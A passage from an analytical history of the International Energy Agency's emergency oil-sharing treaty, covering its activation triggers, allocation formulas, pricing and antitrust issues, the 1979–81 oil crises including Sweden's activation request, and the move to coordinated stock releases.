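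Some limit of this kind was probably necessary. Read literally, the treaty could require every member to send oil to a country whose ports had been closed for ten days by a strike. The IEA history accepts that these judgements make the trigger somewhat less automatic, but points out that politically neutral civil servants still make them. This is a fair answer to the worry that governments would decide for themselves whether they had to share, but it is less convincing as a claim that the decision stayed technical. To find that an exporter has cut supplies for political reasons, an official has to judge another government's motives, and announcing that conclusion could make the dispute worse.

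The letter also did not amend the treaty, which would have required a unanimous decision by the Governing Board. The manual applies the letter to findings by the Secretariat. But when the Board itself decides whether the conditions for activation are met, the treaty refers it to the articles that contain the thresholds, and those articles do not mention the cause of a shortage. A member could therefore argue that a shortage caused by a strike still entitles it to help, even after the Secretariat has turned it down.

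### If the Secretariat makes no finding

The deadlines in Article 19 start only when the Secretariat makes a finding, and until then governments have nothing to block. The treaty sets no penalty if the Secretariat fails to make a finding it should have made. Article 21 does allow any member country to request one. If the Secretariat has not made the finding within 72 hours, the country can take the matter to the Management Committee and then to the Governing Board, which must meet within nine days of the original request.

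This gives a country in difficulty a quick hearing, but on much worse terms. The Board now has to decide by majority that the conditions are met, so if it does not act, the system stays inactive. Article 21 also sets no deadline for the Board's decision and does not repeat the 15-day limit for putting the measures into effect.

A country that is short of oil needs much more support if the Secretariat has not made a finding. If the Secretariat finds that the country alone is short, it needs the support of only three other members to make sharing mandatory. Without a finding, it needs 114 votes. The request then fails if the United States, Japan, Germany and France do not support it, because the other 26 countries together have only 109 votes.

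Article 22 also lets the Board act without a finding. The Board can adopt, by unanimous vote, any appropriate emergency measures that the treaty does not provide for. Abstentions do not count against unanimity, and no particular shortfall is necessary. The IEA history suggests that members could also use this power to shorten the normal timetable, and even to begin on the first day of a crisis. The wording fits new kinds of measures better than faster use of existing ones, but probably nobody would object if every government agreed. Article 22 is useful when members already want to act together, as they later did when they released stocks case by case, but it does not help a country whose partners are reluctant.

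The procedure was therefore close to automatic only after the Secretariat had made a finding. The Secretariat had no deadline for making one, so officials who doubted their data or expected resistance from members could wait. If they did, the decision passed back to governments, and a country that wanted oil had to win the kind of vote the founders had tried to make unnecessary.

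## What activation would have required of each country

Activation could have obliged a country to give up oil even if all its deliveries were still arriving. Henderson noted in *The IEA Oil-Sharing Plan* (1987) that the members had fixed both the trigger and the allocation formula in advance. Each government could therefore estimate before any crisis whether it was more likely to give or receive oil.

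### The formula for a group-wide shortage

Article 7 of the *Agreement on an International Energy Program* starts from permissible consumption, the amount a country may still use after the mandatory cut. This is 93 percent of its normal consumption, or 90 percent once the group reaches the 12 percent threshold.

If the remaining oil cannot cover the members' combined permissible consumption, emergency reserves have to fill the gap. Each country's part of the gap is its reserve drawdown obligation, which is proportional to the reserves it must hold. Because those reserves equal 90 days of net imports, a country with a third of the group's net imports has to cover a third of the gap. What remains is the country's supply right:

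**supply right = permissible consumption − reserve drawdown obligation**

The last step is to compare the country's supply right with the oil it actually has, which is its normal production plus the net imports still reaching it. The difference is the country's allocation right or, if it has more oil than its supply right, its allocation obligation.

Suppose the group has only two members. Country A uses 60 units of oil a day, producing 40 and importing 20. Country B uses 40, producing 5 and importing 35. A war cuts B's imports by 10 units and leaves A's unchanged. The group has lost 10 percent of its oil, so both countries must cut consumption by 7 percent.

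| | A | B | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal consumption | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Permissible consumption | 55.80 | 37.20 | 93 |
| Reserve drawdown obligation | 1.09 | 1.91 | 3 |
| Supply right | 54.71 | 35.29 | 90 |
| Oil available | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Result | Gives 5.29 | Receives 5.29 | 0 |

Permissible consumption is 93 units and supplies are 90, leaving a gap of 3 units that the two countries divide in the ratio of their imports, 20 to 35. The supply rights together equal the oil available, so B receives what A gives up. After drawing on its reserves, each country can use 93 percent of its normal amount.

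A's obligation is almost 9 percent of its normal consumption, although it lost no oil. It meets 4.2 units of this by cutting consumption and draws the other 1.09 from its reserves. If A had lost the 10 units instead of B, the supply rights would have been the same, because they depend on the group's total loss, and A would have received 4.71 units from B. This is the insurance Davignon described, and it requires a country spared by a crisis to share the loss.

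The formula also discourages some kinds of evasion. A government that fails to cut consumption does not receive more oil, because its supply right is calculated as if it had made the cut. A government that saves more than required keeps its full allocation right. Under Article 16, a country may also use reserves above the required level instead of cutting consumption. Country A could have met its whole obligation this way if it had enough of these extra reserves.

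It was less certain that members could use all of their required reserves, because they could count stocks that refineries and pipelines needed for normal operation. IEA officials told GAO that this broad definition was a political compromise. In its 1981 review, GAO cited an estimate by the National Petroleum Council, an American advisory body, that only 23 of the 153 days of reserves the United States had reported in 1976 were "pure reserves". In 1981, a large drawdown obligation could have forced Americans to cut consumption by more than 7 percent, but by 1985 the government's Strategic Petroleum Reserve exceeded the 90-day requirement.

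### The formula for a single country

Article 8 sets a simpler rule for the selective trigger. The affected country must absorb a loss of up to 7 percent of its normal consumption and has an allocation right only for the loss above that level. If it normally uses 100 units of oil and loses 10, it does without 7 and receives 3.

The other members provide those 3 units in proportion to their consumption, regardless of how much they produce or import. If three partners normally use 600, 300 and 100 units, they supply 1.8, 0.9 and 0.3. They can take the oil from stocks or free it up by using less, but they have no duty to cut their own consumption by 7 percent. If the shortage affects only a major region of a country, the theoretical contribution of that country's other regions reduces what foreign partners owe.

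Helping a single country would therefore have required little of its partners. In this example, they give up only 0.3 percent of their normal consumption, compared with A's 9 percent. The country in difficulty, however, had to go through an emergency procedure to recover less than a third of its loss.

### Who would have owed oil

In real crises, several countries are likely to lose imports at once. Dieter Kempermann, a senior member of the Secretariat, worked out a five-country example in a 1977 paper, which GAO used in its 1981 review. Each country loses 15 percent of its imports, so the group loses 9 percent of its oil. The last column of the table shows the same formula applied to an embargo that takes the same amount of oil from Country A alone. Quantities are in thousands of barrels per day.

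| Country | Normal consumption | Share imported | Equal percentage loss of imports | Embargo on A alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 42% | Gives 128 | Receives 397 |
| B | 2,000 | 100% | Receives 93 | Gives 207 |
| C | 1,000 | 100% | Receives 47 | Gives 103 |
| D | 500 | 100% | Receives 23 | Gives 52 |
| E | 500 | 0% | Gives 35 | Gives 35 |

Country A resembles the United States, which at the time produced more than half of the oil it used. When every country loses the same share of its imports, A loses 375,000 barrels per day and must give up another 128,000. A country with the same import share that used 16 million barrels per day, roughly the American level in the early 1980s, would have had to give up about 340,000 barrels per day.

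For losses of this kind, Article 7 reduces to a short expression, in which a negative result is an obligation:

**allocation right = 7% × normal consumption × (country's import share ÷ group's import share − 1)**

The formula no longer includes the size of the loss. Between the 7 and 12 percent thresholds, a country less dependent on imports than the group as a whole always owes oil, and a more dependent country always receives it. Beyond 12 percent, the formula's first term becomes 10 percent, so every right and obligation grows by more than two-fifths.

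IEA members differed greatly in how much they depended on imported oil. According to GAO's 1985 report, 17 of the 21 imported between 80 and 100 percent of their oil. Most governments could therefore expect to receive oil in a general shortage, and much of it would have to come from a few producers.

GAO concluded in 1981 that the United States would have to divert oil to other members in most disruptions, and would gain mainly if it were the target of an embargo. The State Department objected that the result depended on whose exports stopped, and that the United States could also receive oil if a crisis cut off supplies from Africa or the Western Hemisphere. But its officials conceded to GAO that a large enough loss from those regions was extremely unlikely, and that the country would owe oil in the "overwhelming majority" of disruptions without an embargo.

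In 1984, the energy secretary told Congress that the United States was unlikely to owe oil. The country could avoid owing any if high prices and releases from the Strategic Petroleum Reserve led American companies to import so much less that its remaining supplies fell below its supply right. GAO thought the secretary's view optimistic, because companies had built up stocks in earlier crises and might do so again. Another administration analysis acknowledged that the country could owe oil in many cases.

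Activation would also have given Israel, which was outside the group, a claim on American oil. In agreements of 1979 and 1980, the United States promised to sell Israel oil according to the IEA formula if the general trigger took effect. The promise never came into operation, according to the second volume of the IEA history.

Norway dealt more directly with the prospect of owing oil. According to IEA's *Norway* (2011), it joined in 1975 on terms that let its government decide case by case whether and how to take part in emergency sharing. As a net exporter, Norway resembled Country E, which gives up oil in both scenarios.

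The United States accepted a more binding commitment, and it considered more than the amount of oil it might owe. *The International Energy Agency's mandatory oil sharing agreement* traces the plan to Kissinger's fear that a scramble for oil would strain the Western alliance and move Western Europe towards the Arab position in the Middle East. American officials also told GAO that giving up some oil was a small sacrifice for cooperation. A country could therefore lose oil under the formula and still consider the treaty worthwhile.

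### How the oil would move

Companies controlled most of the oil, so the system relied on them to move it and used government orders only as a last resort. The executive director would act as allocation coordinator, telling companies and governments each month how much oil each country owed or could receive. Company experts would work with the Secretariat in Paris, and oil could then move in three ways:

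- **Voluntary changes by companies.** A company could redirect a tanker from a country with too much oil to one with too little, without any request from the IEA.
- **Matched offers.** At the IEA's request, companies could offer to supply or receive oil. In some offers, a buyer and seller had already agreed on a deal. In others, only one side had come forward, and the experts in Paris looked for a partner. The coordinator had to approve each offer before the oil moved.
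- **Government orders.** If a large imbalance remained, the Standing Group on Emergency Questions could determine that governments had to order companies to ship the oil. This determination was binding on the governments concerned.

The cycle would repeat every month until the emergency ended. In the 1983 test, voluntary changes removed half of the imbalance and matched offers removed almost all the rest. The result is encouraging about the logistics, but no oil moved and the test left out price. The Industry Advisory Board, a panel of oil companies that advises the IEA, had warned after the 1980 test that willingness to make offers in a real emergency would depend largely on their terms.

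According to GAO, the major companies' share of internationally traded crude oil fell from 75 percent in 1973 to 42 percent by the end of 1979. Direct contracts between governments grew by about half in 1979, to 5.8 mb/d. Some exporters used them to control where their oil went, which left less oil for companies to redirect. The Secretariat was less worried by June 1981, because most of this oil seemed to end up in the companies' supply systems.

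### What the receiving country would pay

The treaty settled how much oil a country would receive but not exactly what it would pay. Article 10 bases the price on "comparable commercial transactions", without defining them. In an emergency, oil under a long-term contract might cost much less than a single cargo bought at the spot price for immediate delivery.

The IEA's first rules, from 1975, favoured contract prices and called for no abnormal profits or losses from an emergency. During the Iranian crisis, oil companies reported that contract prices had disappeared and they could buy oil only at spot prices. The companies and the US government wanted to remove the preference for contract prices. Other governments feared that using spot prices would raise the price of crude oil.

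In December 1983, the Governing Board decided that comparable transactions did "not exclude any types of transactions in the market". GAO pointed out that this allowed any price from an old contract price to the highest spot price of the crisis. In October 1994, the Board left the price to negotiation between buyer and seller and confirmed that governments could follow their own price policies.

The price of shared oil affected how much of the cost would move from one country to another. If Country A's companies had to sell their 128,000 barrels per day for $10 below the spot price, they would lose about $1.3 million a day and the buyers would gain the same amount. At the spot price, A would still have less oil, but its companies would receive the market price for what they sold. Market pricing made companies more willing to share, but it gave the receiving countries only a right to buy scarce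 oil at a crisis price.

Price controls could prevent them from using even that right. If a government holds the domestic price below the cost of imports, companies lose money importing oil. An IEA analysis of 1978–1982, which GAO summarised, found that 18 of the 21 members controlled prices. Ten of those 18 had or expected supply difficulties, and the difficulties were more serious in three because companies could not pass on the full cost of replacement oil at spot prices.

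A country might also refuse oil because it was too expensive, but keep its allocation right and carry it into the next month. The Secretariat suggested ending that right if arbitrators considered the price fair, but members had not adopted the idea by 1985. GAO acknowledged that the problem might not matter in practice during a severe crisis, when countries could be too eager for oil to argue about its price.

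### Disputes, antitrust and enforcement

Redirecting oil could require companies to break existing contracts and deal with unfamiliar partners. In 1977, the Industry Advisory Board proposed an arbitration centre modelled on the World Bank's centre for investment disputes. Companies especially wanted protection when a government ordered them to ship oil, but governments would not accept claims against themselves for the resulting costs.

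The Dispute Settlement Centre, which the Governing Board created in July 1980, had a much narrower role. It could hear disputes between buyers and sellers about a particular transaction, but only if both had agreed in writing. It could not rule on a country's allocation rights or settle a price the parties were still negotiating. GAO estimated that an eligible case might take six months or more, although the oil could move in the meantime.

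An American regulation of May 1979 let a company refuse an order to supply oil unless the recipient had agreed in advance to arbitration or a similar procedure. If a foreign buyer would not agree, perhaps because of its own country's price policy, the US government would have had to choose between fighting its own company and failing to meet its obligation.

Antitrust law was a separate difficulty, because the system needed competing companies to discuss who should supply oil to whom, which in normal times could look like an illegal agreement to divide the market. In the United States, private plaintiffs could sue for three times their losses. The 1975 energy law gave companies a defence, but set strict conditions on meetings and records. GAO reported that the United States used 20 antitrust monitors during the 1980 test, four or five at any one time, while the European Community used one.

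The American defence also expired every few years unless Congress renewed it. According to the second volume of the IEA history, it lapsed briefly once, and another deadline approached during the 1990–91 Gulf crisis, but Congress acted in time. In 1998, Congress widened the defence to cover coordinated stock releases. European companies had more stable protection under a 1976 letter from the European Commission and a formal ten-year exemption from 1983, which the Commission renewed in 1994.

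Companies also worried about losing customers to competitors that kept their oil. Other member governments had or were preparing rules to divide the burden among companies, but the United States had abolished its oil allocation system in 1981. GAO surveyed American companies in 1984, and 15 answered. Seven of them, with about 55 percent of the surveyed companies' crude oil imports, said they would not or probably would not volunteer oil without a new government scheme. Six others, with about 35 percent, said they would or probably would. This was a serious weakness because the United States was the country most likely to owe a large amount of oil.

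The government could have ordered the companies to share, but GAO expected legal challenges. The law required such orders to serve a long list of aims, including fair prices across regions and full use of American refineries, and the Department of Energy had no detailed rules for applying them.

The treaty has no formal penalties for a government that breaks its obligations. The IEA history argues that members would comply because a serious breach could destroy a system that protected all of them. A country receiving oil also faces a practical penalty, because the formula does not replace oil that it should have saved or taken from reserves. A country that owes oil faces no comparable penalty. In the two-country example, A could keep its 5.29 units and risk losing only its partner's help in a future crisis.

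### Why governments might avoid activation

These requirements gave the United States a clear reason to prefer other measures. Its officials told GAO that the system was onerous and expensive to run, and that it should be activated only in a sudden and severe crisis in which every member would readily accept its obligations. In June 1981, the energy secretary told the other IEA ministers that the system should be a last resort. The United States could argue for a different response before the Secretariat made a finding.

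The behavior of the likely recipients is harder to explain. In Kempermann's example, the three countries that import all their oil receive more with sharing than without it. If most members were in that position, the formula alone should have made them want activation.

But activation could also change the price. An October 1980 Congressional Research Service study, cited by GAO, predicted that exporters would respond by raising prices substantially and breaking contracts with IEA members. The forecast was never tested, but governments had to consider the risk. Country B would import about 1.8 mb/d after sharing, so every extra dollar per barrel would cost it about $1.8 million a day. In return, it would have the right to buy another 93,000 barrels a day, possibly at the spot price.

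The selective trigger, by contrast, would have required the other members to give up little oil, but the small amounts may have made activation less likely. If a country lost 10 percent of its oil, its partners owed it only 3 percent of its normal consumption, which a few companies might supply by redirecting cargoes. In 1979, the Secretariat tried to solve such shortages through informal talks with companies, which avoided the price disputes and legal problems that formal activation could have caused.

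## The 1979–1981 crisis: a price shock below the threshold

The informal talks with oil companies in 1979 were part of the IEA's response to its first real crisis. According to GAO, international oil prices rose from $12–13 a barrel in December 1978 to $30–37 in December 1980. IEA members as a group never lost 7 percent of their supplies. Sweden did, and asked the other members to activate the selective trigger, but they dealt with its shortage in another way.

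### The loss of Iranian oil

In 1978, the world outside the centrally planned economies used about 52 mb/d of oil. About 38 mb/d of that came from OPEC members, and Iran was one of OPEC's three main exporters. According to the second volume of the IEA history, political and labour unrest interrupted Iranian production for months before exports virtually stopped in December.

The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to Selected Diplomatic Posts*, sent to American embassies in late February 1979, put the gross loss at 5 mb/d. Other producers had raised output enough to reduce the net loss to about 2 mb/d. The IEA's Standing Group on Emergency Questions had just accepted a Secretariat estimate that the world shortfall would also average about 2 mb/d over the year.

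Tony Benn, the British energy secretary, told Parliament in April that 2 mb/d was about 4 percent of consumption in the non-communist world and did "not amount to a serious supply crisis" (Hansard, 1979). The IEA got its figure of 5 percent by dividing the same 2 mb/d by its members' consumption of about 40 mb/d, which assumes they would bear the whole world's loss. By the Secretariat's proportional method, the group lost about 1.5 mb/d, or slightly less than 4 percent. This fits Scott's estimate that the shortfall was about half the level required to activate the trigger.

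The group came closer to the threshold than these figures suggest. If no other producer had replaced the lost Iranian oil, the same method would have given a loss of almost 10 percent. The group's loss would have reached 7 percent if other producers had replaced less than about 1.4 mb/d, instead of the 3 mb/d in the State Department's figures. Whether the members had to share their oil therefore depended largely on how much Saudi Arabia and a few other exporters chose to produce.

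The Secretariat also had poor data for a close decision. GAO concluded that nobody could have decided on the trigger in early 1979 with firm assurance that a 7 percent shortage existed, and that extra Saudi oil made the decision unnecessary. The average forecasting error of 4.2 percent was larger than the gap between the estimated loss and the threshold. Part of the problem was that Texaco, the third-largest American oil company, withheld its supply and demand forecasts until May because of antitrust concerns. The journalist Brian Donovan reported this from internal IEA, government and company documents (Donovan (1981), in *A Crisis of Oil Information*).

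### The pledge to cut demand

In its February telegram, the State Department rejected two alternatives to reducing demand. It expected companies to hold on to their stocks, and feared that releasing them would leave too little for the next winter. It also opposed letting higher prices balance supply and demand, because this would cause inflation and probably a recession, and OPEC was likely to make the increase permanent. A joint cut in demand would ease the market and show exporters that the importing countries were willing to do their share.

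Other governments were less convinced. Warren Christopher, then deputy secretary of state, warned President Carter that Germany and Japan would probably resist most strongly. Germany preferred to rely on higher prices, which its economy could bear better than most. Japan argued that it could save oil only by cutting supplies to industry, which would slow its growth.

On 1–2 March, the Governing Board agreed that members would reduce their demand on the world market by about 2 mb/d. Each government could choose its own measures, such as saving energy, switching to other fuels, producing more oil at home or changing domestic prices. Britain, for example, planned to burn much less oil in power stations, according to Hansard. The Board called the decision an expression of "firm political determination" that created no legally binding commitments.

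Members missed the 5 percent target. By GAO's figures, the United States and a few others did better than the rest, which had reduced their expected consumption by an average of only 2.6 percent by the end of 1979. The State Department thought this assessment too harsh, because fourth-quarter savings were running at about 1.5 mb/d, or 3.5 percent. That was still well below the target, and a department official said in March 1981 that the decision had not been effective.

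The design of the pledge explains much of this. The 2 mb/d was a target for the group, and the decision did not set how much each country had to save, only that all were expected to achieve "equivalent results". The IEA history acknowledges that this made responsibility diffuse and accountability difficult.

Measuring the savings was also hard, because members had pledged cuts from the demand they expected in 1979. Suppose a country forecasts demand of 1 mb/d and then uses 0.95. It appears to have met its 5 percent target, but if the forecast was 5 percent too high, its policies have saved nothing. In October, the Board was still discussing the statistical difficulties of assessing members' progress. The treaty's mandatory restraint avoids both problems because it sets the same percentage cut for every country and measures it against past consumption.

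Some national policies worked against the pledge to import less oil. In 1979, for example, the US government temporarily subsidised heating oil imports, which GAO considered inconsistent with the country's IEA commitment.

When ministers met on 22 May, they still saw a shortfall of 2 mb/d and no sign of improvement for 1980. They extended the pledge into 1980 and promised to carry it out more vigorously. Prices were then rising towards $25 a barrel, and later in the year they reached $25–30, about double their January level. In December, after this increase, ministers finally set an import target for each country for 1980, which made each government responsible for its own figure. They also lowered the group's import objective for 1985 from 26 to 24.6 mb/d, as Scott noted.

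### Was there a shortage at all?

Some of the IEA's staff doubted that lost production could explain such a large price increase. Joachim Koenig, a former Exxon executive, was the Secretariat's emergency allocation coordinator and received confidential monthly data from 33 large oil companies. He wrote a report on the crisis that the IEA did not publish. Donovan reconstructed its main findings from other internal documents.

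Koenig thought the companies had made a fairly small shortage worse by building up excessive stocks in the spring and early summer of 1979, and had told governments too little about how much oil was available. Governments worried too much about heating oil for the next winter and, from about April, pressed companies to rebuild heating oil stocks, which contributed to petrol shortages and higher spot prices. Koenig called this a "crisis of information". He pointed out that a shortfall of less than 5 percent had hurt Western countries as badly as a cut of 8 percent in 1973–74.

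A confidential Secretariat analysis of 28 March, less than four weeks after the pledge, supports part of this account. The Secretariat found that oil was reaching the importing countries but "appears to be sticking in the distribution system", which it attributed to reasonable caution and perhaps some speculation. Iranian production also recovered faster than Washington had assumed. In an internal paper, the US Department of Energy based the estimate of a 2 mb/d shortage on the assumption that Iran would produce only about 0.8 mb/d until early 1980, but Iran was producing 4 mb/d by April 1979.

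Oil executives replied that Koenig was judging with hindsight, and that keeping extra oil was a sensible precaution against another stoppage because Iran's new government was unstable. The Energy and Justice departments also blamed the American shortage on the loss of Iranian oil. But heating oil stocks returned to normal by early autumn, although the president of Exxon International had told senators in March that there was "no hope" of this. Many companies in the United States also held more petrol during the queues of May and June than they had a year earlier. Stocks would probably not have recovered so quickly if a large loss of supply had gone undetected.

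These accounts are easier to reconcile if demand includes oil bought for storage. There could be enough oil for current consumption but too little for every company to refill its tanks at once. Each buyer had a good reason to want more stocks, but together they drove up the price. The treaty's formula would not have counted this kind of shortage, so the group's shortfall could stay below 7 percent while its own companies and governments caused much of the price rise.

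Antitrust law made it harder for the IEA to discourage this buying. According to Donovan, company representatives walked out of a meeting on 18 May as soon as the discussion turned to price, because their lawyers had warned that any joint effort to influence prices might be illegal.

### Sweden's request

Sweden was more exposed to the spot market than most countries. In the 1979 article *Kris i oljeförsörjningen*, the Swedish diplomat and oil specialist Lundberg estimated that about a third of the country's oil imports depended on it. Oil supplied about 70 percent of Sweden's energy, and no country spent more per person on oil imports. In May, a government delegation proposed preparing for rationing in case supplies did not improve, partly because stocks were too small for another severe winter.

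By March 1979, the Secretariat's assessment showed that some members had individual losses above 7 percent, according to the IEA history. But the Secretariat made no finding, so Sweden itself had to apply to the Governing Board. Its request that May was the only formal request to activate a trigger in the IEA's first twenty years.

The Board considered the request immediately after the ministers' meeting of 22 May. According to the history, Sweden's shortfall exceeded 7 percent, but the Board found too little support for activating the system. The Board asked the Secretariat to examine the case further and consult oil companies. Without a finding, the lack of support was enough to keep the system inactive.

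David Howell, the new British energy secretary, had chaired the ministers' meeting. The next day, according to Hansard, he told Parliament that the Board was considering whether it needed "the whole apparatus of international allocation" or whether suppliers could help Sweden directly. Howell argued that the importing countries would "all sink or swim together", but he also had to answer complaints about oil leaving Britain. The national shortfall was 1 percent or less, yet one Scottish member demanded to know why the country was exporting 40 percent of its North Sea crude while filling stations in Scotland were rationing petrol. Even a small formal obligation to Sweden could have been awkward to defend. In June, according to Hansard, another minister would not say in advance how much North Sea oil the sharing system might require, but he noted that Britain could also receive oil.

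The Secretariat blamed Sweden's shortage on the weather, Soviet deliveries, price controls and technical problems. In June, Lantzke identified several large companies that were willing to consider helping if Sweden asked. The IEA history reports that the causes of the shortage then began to disappear, and concludes that the system did not need to be activated.

Donovan's account is less flattering to the companies. On 23 May, the day Howell spoke in Parliament, Koenig held a 90-minute conference call with Gulf, an American oil company. According to a Gulf memo, the company normally bought 8–10 percent of its summer oil products for Sweden on the spot market, but might not do so at current prices. Sweden had just raised its prices by $25 a ton, roughly $3.40 a barrel, and claimed they were now in the middle of the European range. Gulf thought the increase was too small to cover the cost of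 additional supplies, and ranked Sweden among its worst-performing markets in Europe.

Exxon was more guarded, telling Koenig on 12 June that it was sharing the burden fairly among countries but that its Swedish subsidiary might turn down oil that did not meet its "profitability criteria". In March, the president of Exxon International had assured American senators that the company was applying the same percentage cut everywhere, regardless of profits. A planning manager later told Donovan that the companies were being asked to sell expensive spot oil at a loss, and that refusing was their only way to put pressure on the Swedish government.

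Carl Tham, then Sweden's energy minister, recalled that Shell had threatened to sell its spot oil elsewhere in Europe unless prices rose, and that Sweden lost some cargoes. When the government complained to the IEA, he said, the agency replied that it was "always possible to buy oil" at a higher price. Sweden raised its prices several times, and enough oil began to arrive. By then, the outlook was confusing. Lundberg's article opens with a day in June when petrol prices rose and people everywhere were discussing rationing, while a newspaper ran a headline saying Sweden could be flooded with oil.

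Both accounts agree that price controls mattered, but they differ mainly on what finally brought in the oil. The IEA history stresses the companies' willingness to help and the passing of temporary problems, while Tham and the company memos suggest that Sweden had to pay more first. The second explanation is more convincing for the oil Sweden bought on the spot market, since companies could earn more by selling it in other countries. It does not rule out the first, because better weather and a recovery in Soviet deliveries would have reduced Sweden's need for this oil.

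The other members had a reasonable economic argument against activation. Activation would have entitled Sweden to oil covering only the part of its loss above 7 percent, and companies would still have lost money supplying that oil unless Sweden raised its prices. GAO also credited the informal talks with avoiding a dispute within the IEA.

The legal argument for refusing was much weaker. The treaty makes no exception for price controls or technical problems, and Lantzke's letter on excluded causes came more than a year later. The IEA history's account of the request states without qualification that Sweden's shortfall was above 7 percent, although its section on emergency measures says only that individual countries "might have" reached the selective trigger in 1979–1981. If the 7 percent account is right, Sweden met the treaty's numerical condition, and the Secretariat and the other governments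 chose not to act on it.

Low prices discouraged supply to Italy as well as Sweden. Donovan reported that Italy's shortage was worse than most of Europe's and continued into 1980. The IEA asked Mobil to send more oil there and met the same objection, that Italian prices were well below the European average.

### The Iran–Iraq war

The second phase of the crisis began in September 1980, when Iran and Iraq went to war. Within days, according to GAO, the market lost 3.8 mb/d of the 17.5 mb/d of crude oil that Persian Gulf countries were exporting. Iraq accounted for about 3 mb/d of the loss and Iran for the rest. Turkey, Portugal, Spain, Japan, Italy and France had been among Iraq's main customers.

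Conditions were better than in early 1979 because members were using less oil and had large stocks. At a special meeting on 1 October, the Governing Board reversed the previous year's approach and made drawing on stocks its main response. Members agreed to urge companies to avoid "abnormal purchases" on the spot market and to draw enough oil from storage in the fourth quarter to balance supply and demand.

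Spot prices kept rising at first, reaching about $40 a barrel by December, a third higher than a few months earlier. The IEA feared that 1981 would be worse. In late November, it concluded that small production increases elsewhere would probably not replace the lost exports, that companies could draw on stocks only temporarily, and that some companies were reluctant to move oil to the countries that needed it. If the market kept deteriorating, the conditions for activating the sharing system might arise in 1981.

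Ministers responded on 9 December by extending the stock policy into the new year. They encouraged buyers with plenty of oil to postpone purchases, and let governments relax stockholding rules that might force companies to buy. Members effectively gave up their right to hold each other to 90 days of emergency reserves. The executive director would also identify countries with particularly severe shortages, consult them and look for ways to get them more oil.

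GAO described this last measure as an informal sharing system and warned that it could replace the selective trigger, although the State and Energy departments disputed its account of the December decisions. A country would no longer need a 7 percent loss to receive help, but it would have no right to a set amount. This complicated American participation, which Congress had authorised on the assumption that oil sharing would begin only at 7 percent. The IEA history supports GAO's interpretation, recording that members explicitly wanted to keep countries out of situations that would justify using the "relatively heavy and costly selective trigger". Members had avoided the trigger in 1979 after Sweden asked for it, and in 1980 they set up an alternative before any country made a request.

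Turkey was the main test of the new approach. It had lost Iraqi oil when a pipeline closed, its stocks were low, and it was short of money. The IEA consulted the Turkish government and looked for help, but had found no conclusive solution by January 1981, when pipeline deliveries brought more oil. Activating the oil-sharing system might not have solved the problem either, since Turkey would still have had to pay for the oil.

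### Did the stock appeals work?

By January 1981, the worst of the crisis was over, although the war continued. The appeals to use stocks seem to have worked much better than the demand pledge of 1979. But in *Oil Supply and Price: What Went Right in 1980?*, a 1982 paper for the Royal Institute of International Affairs that the IEA history quotes at length, Daniel Badger and Robert Belgrave thought refiners would probably have reduced their stocks even if the IEA had not asked, because business was slack, their tanks were full, high interest rates made oil expensive to store, and there were growing signs that the market was weak.

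Badger and Belgrave nevertheless believed that official encouragement, restraint in competitive bidding and the willingness to let companies use the 90-day reserves "did much" to end the crisis. Permission to use reserves could matter even to a company that already wanted to sell, because stockholding rules might otherwise have prevented it. Their doubts apply more to the appeals for companies to do what was already in their own interest.

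This also makes it hard to credit the better result in 1980 to better policy. In early 1979, stocks were low and companies were trying to build them up, so a similar appeal would have asked them to take a risk just when they feared another interruption. That fear was part of the reason they bought so much oil, which worsened the first phase of the crisis but left them with large stocks to draw on by late 1980.

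GAO listed several other reasons why the shortage expected in 1981 did not occur. Iran and Iraq began exporting more again, and some other OPEC countries increased production. Oil consumption had also fallen by about 7.5 percent in 1980, because of slower economic growth, higher prices and energy policies dating back to the first oil crisis. The general trigger would have required a cut of about the same size, but this decline came with oil prices more than twice as high as in 1978.

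## Stock releases decided case by case, 1981–2022

By early 1981, IEA members had twice responded to a large loss of oil with measures agreed case by case. They made this approach a standing procedure through decisions in 1981, 1984 and 1995. The treaty and its 7 percent trigger stayed in force, but members eventually agreed to try the new procedure before the treaty's, however large the loss.

### The decision of December 1981

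The Iranian crisis had shown that a loss well below 7 percent could do serious economic damage. According to the IEA history, officials discussed the problem under names such as "mini-crisis", "creeping crisis" and "simplified sharing system". In February 1981, a group of all the members, chaired by Lantzke, began looking for a solution. On 10 December 1981, the Governing Board adopted a procedure for deciding what to do about smaller losses, instead of lowering the threshold or writing a lighter set of automatic obligations for them.

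Under this procedure, the Secretariat watches supply, demand and stocks continuously. If a disruption occurs, the executive director consults governments and can start the emergency surveys. If serious economic damage looks possible, the Board must meet promptly and decide "what action, if any, is necessary". Members had never before committed themselves to holding such a meeting.

The decision lists six measures for the Board to consider, all of which members had tried in the previous three years:

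- discouraging abnormal purchases on the spot market
- reducing consumption
- switching to other fuels
- keeping domestic oil production high
- drawing on stocks
- informal efforts to relieve shortages in particular countries

None of the six is compulsory. If the Board adopts one, it applies to every member, but each government works out the details under its own law.

The words "if any" distinguish this procedure from the treaty's, under which measures go ahead after a finding unless governments stop them. If the Board meets and fails to agree, it has still complied with the 1981 decision, and no joint action follows.

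### The 1984 decision and the case for using stocks

Members considered stock releases the most promising of the six measures. The Secretariat argued in a 1984 paper, quoted in the IEA history, that a release puts extra oil on the market at once. Because buyers can see how much is coming, they expect smaller price increases and have less reason to panic. Consumption can stay close to normal. The Secretariat also argued that using the stocks adds nothing to the economic damage, because governments paid for the oil before the crisis.

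The first two arguments are based on the experience of 1979, when members promised savings they could hardly measure and companies drove up the price by filling their tanks. The argument about cost is weaker, because governments usually have to replace what they release. Clayton (2012), in *Lessons Learned From the 2011 Strategic Petroleum Reserve Release*, pointed out that traders expect these purchases, which can push prices up again. He added that a release can alarm traders if they take it as a sign that exporters have little spare capacity. Oil released early is also unavailable if the crisis gets worse.

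On 11 July 1984, the Board adopted its Decision on Stocks and Supply Disruptions, which created the Co-ordinated Emergency Response Measures (CERM). The United States had urged its partners to adopt it, according to the Department of Energy's *Voluntary Agreement and Plan of Action to Implement the International Energy Program* (1998), a notice on antitrust rules for oil companies. MEES reported in *IEA Executive Director Describes Oil Stock draw Agreement* that Helga Steeg, the IEA's executive director, called the agreement a "major extension" of the agency's abilities.

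The procedure starts when the chairman of the Governing Board determines that the world has suffered, or is about to suffer, a "significant net loss" of oil. The chairman must take spare production capacity into account but has no numerical threshold to apply. The Board must then meet promptly to consider the cause of the disruption, its likely size and duration, the state of the world economy, the available stocks and the effects on particular countries.

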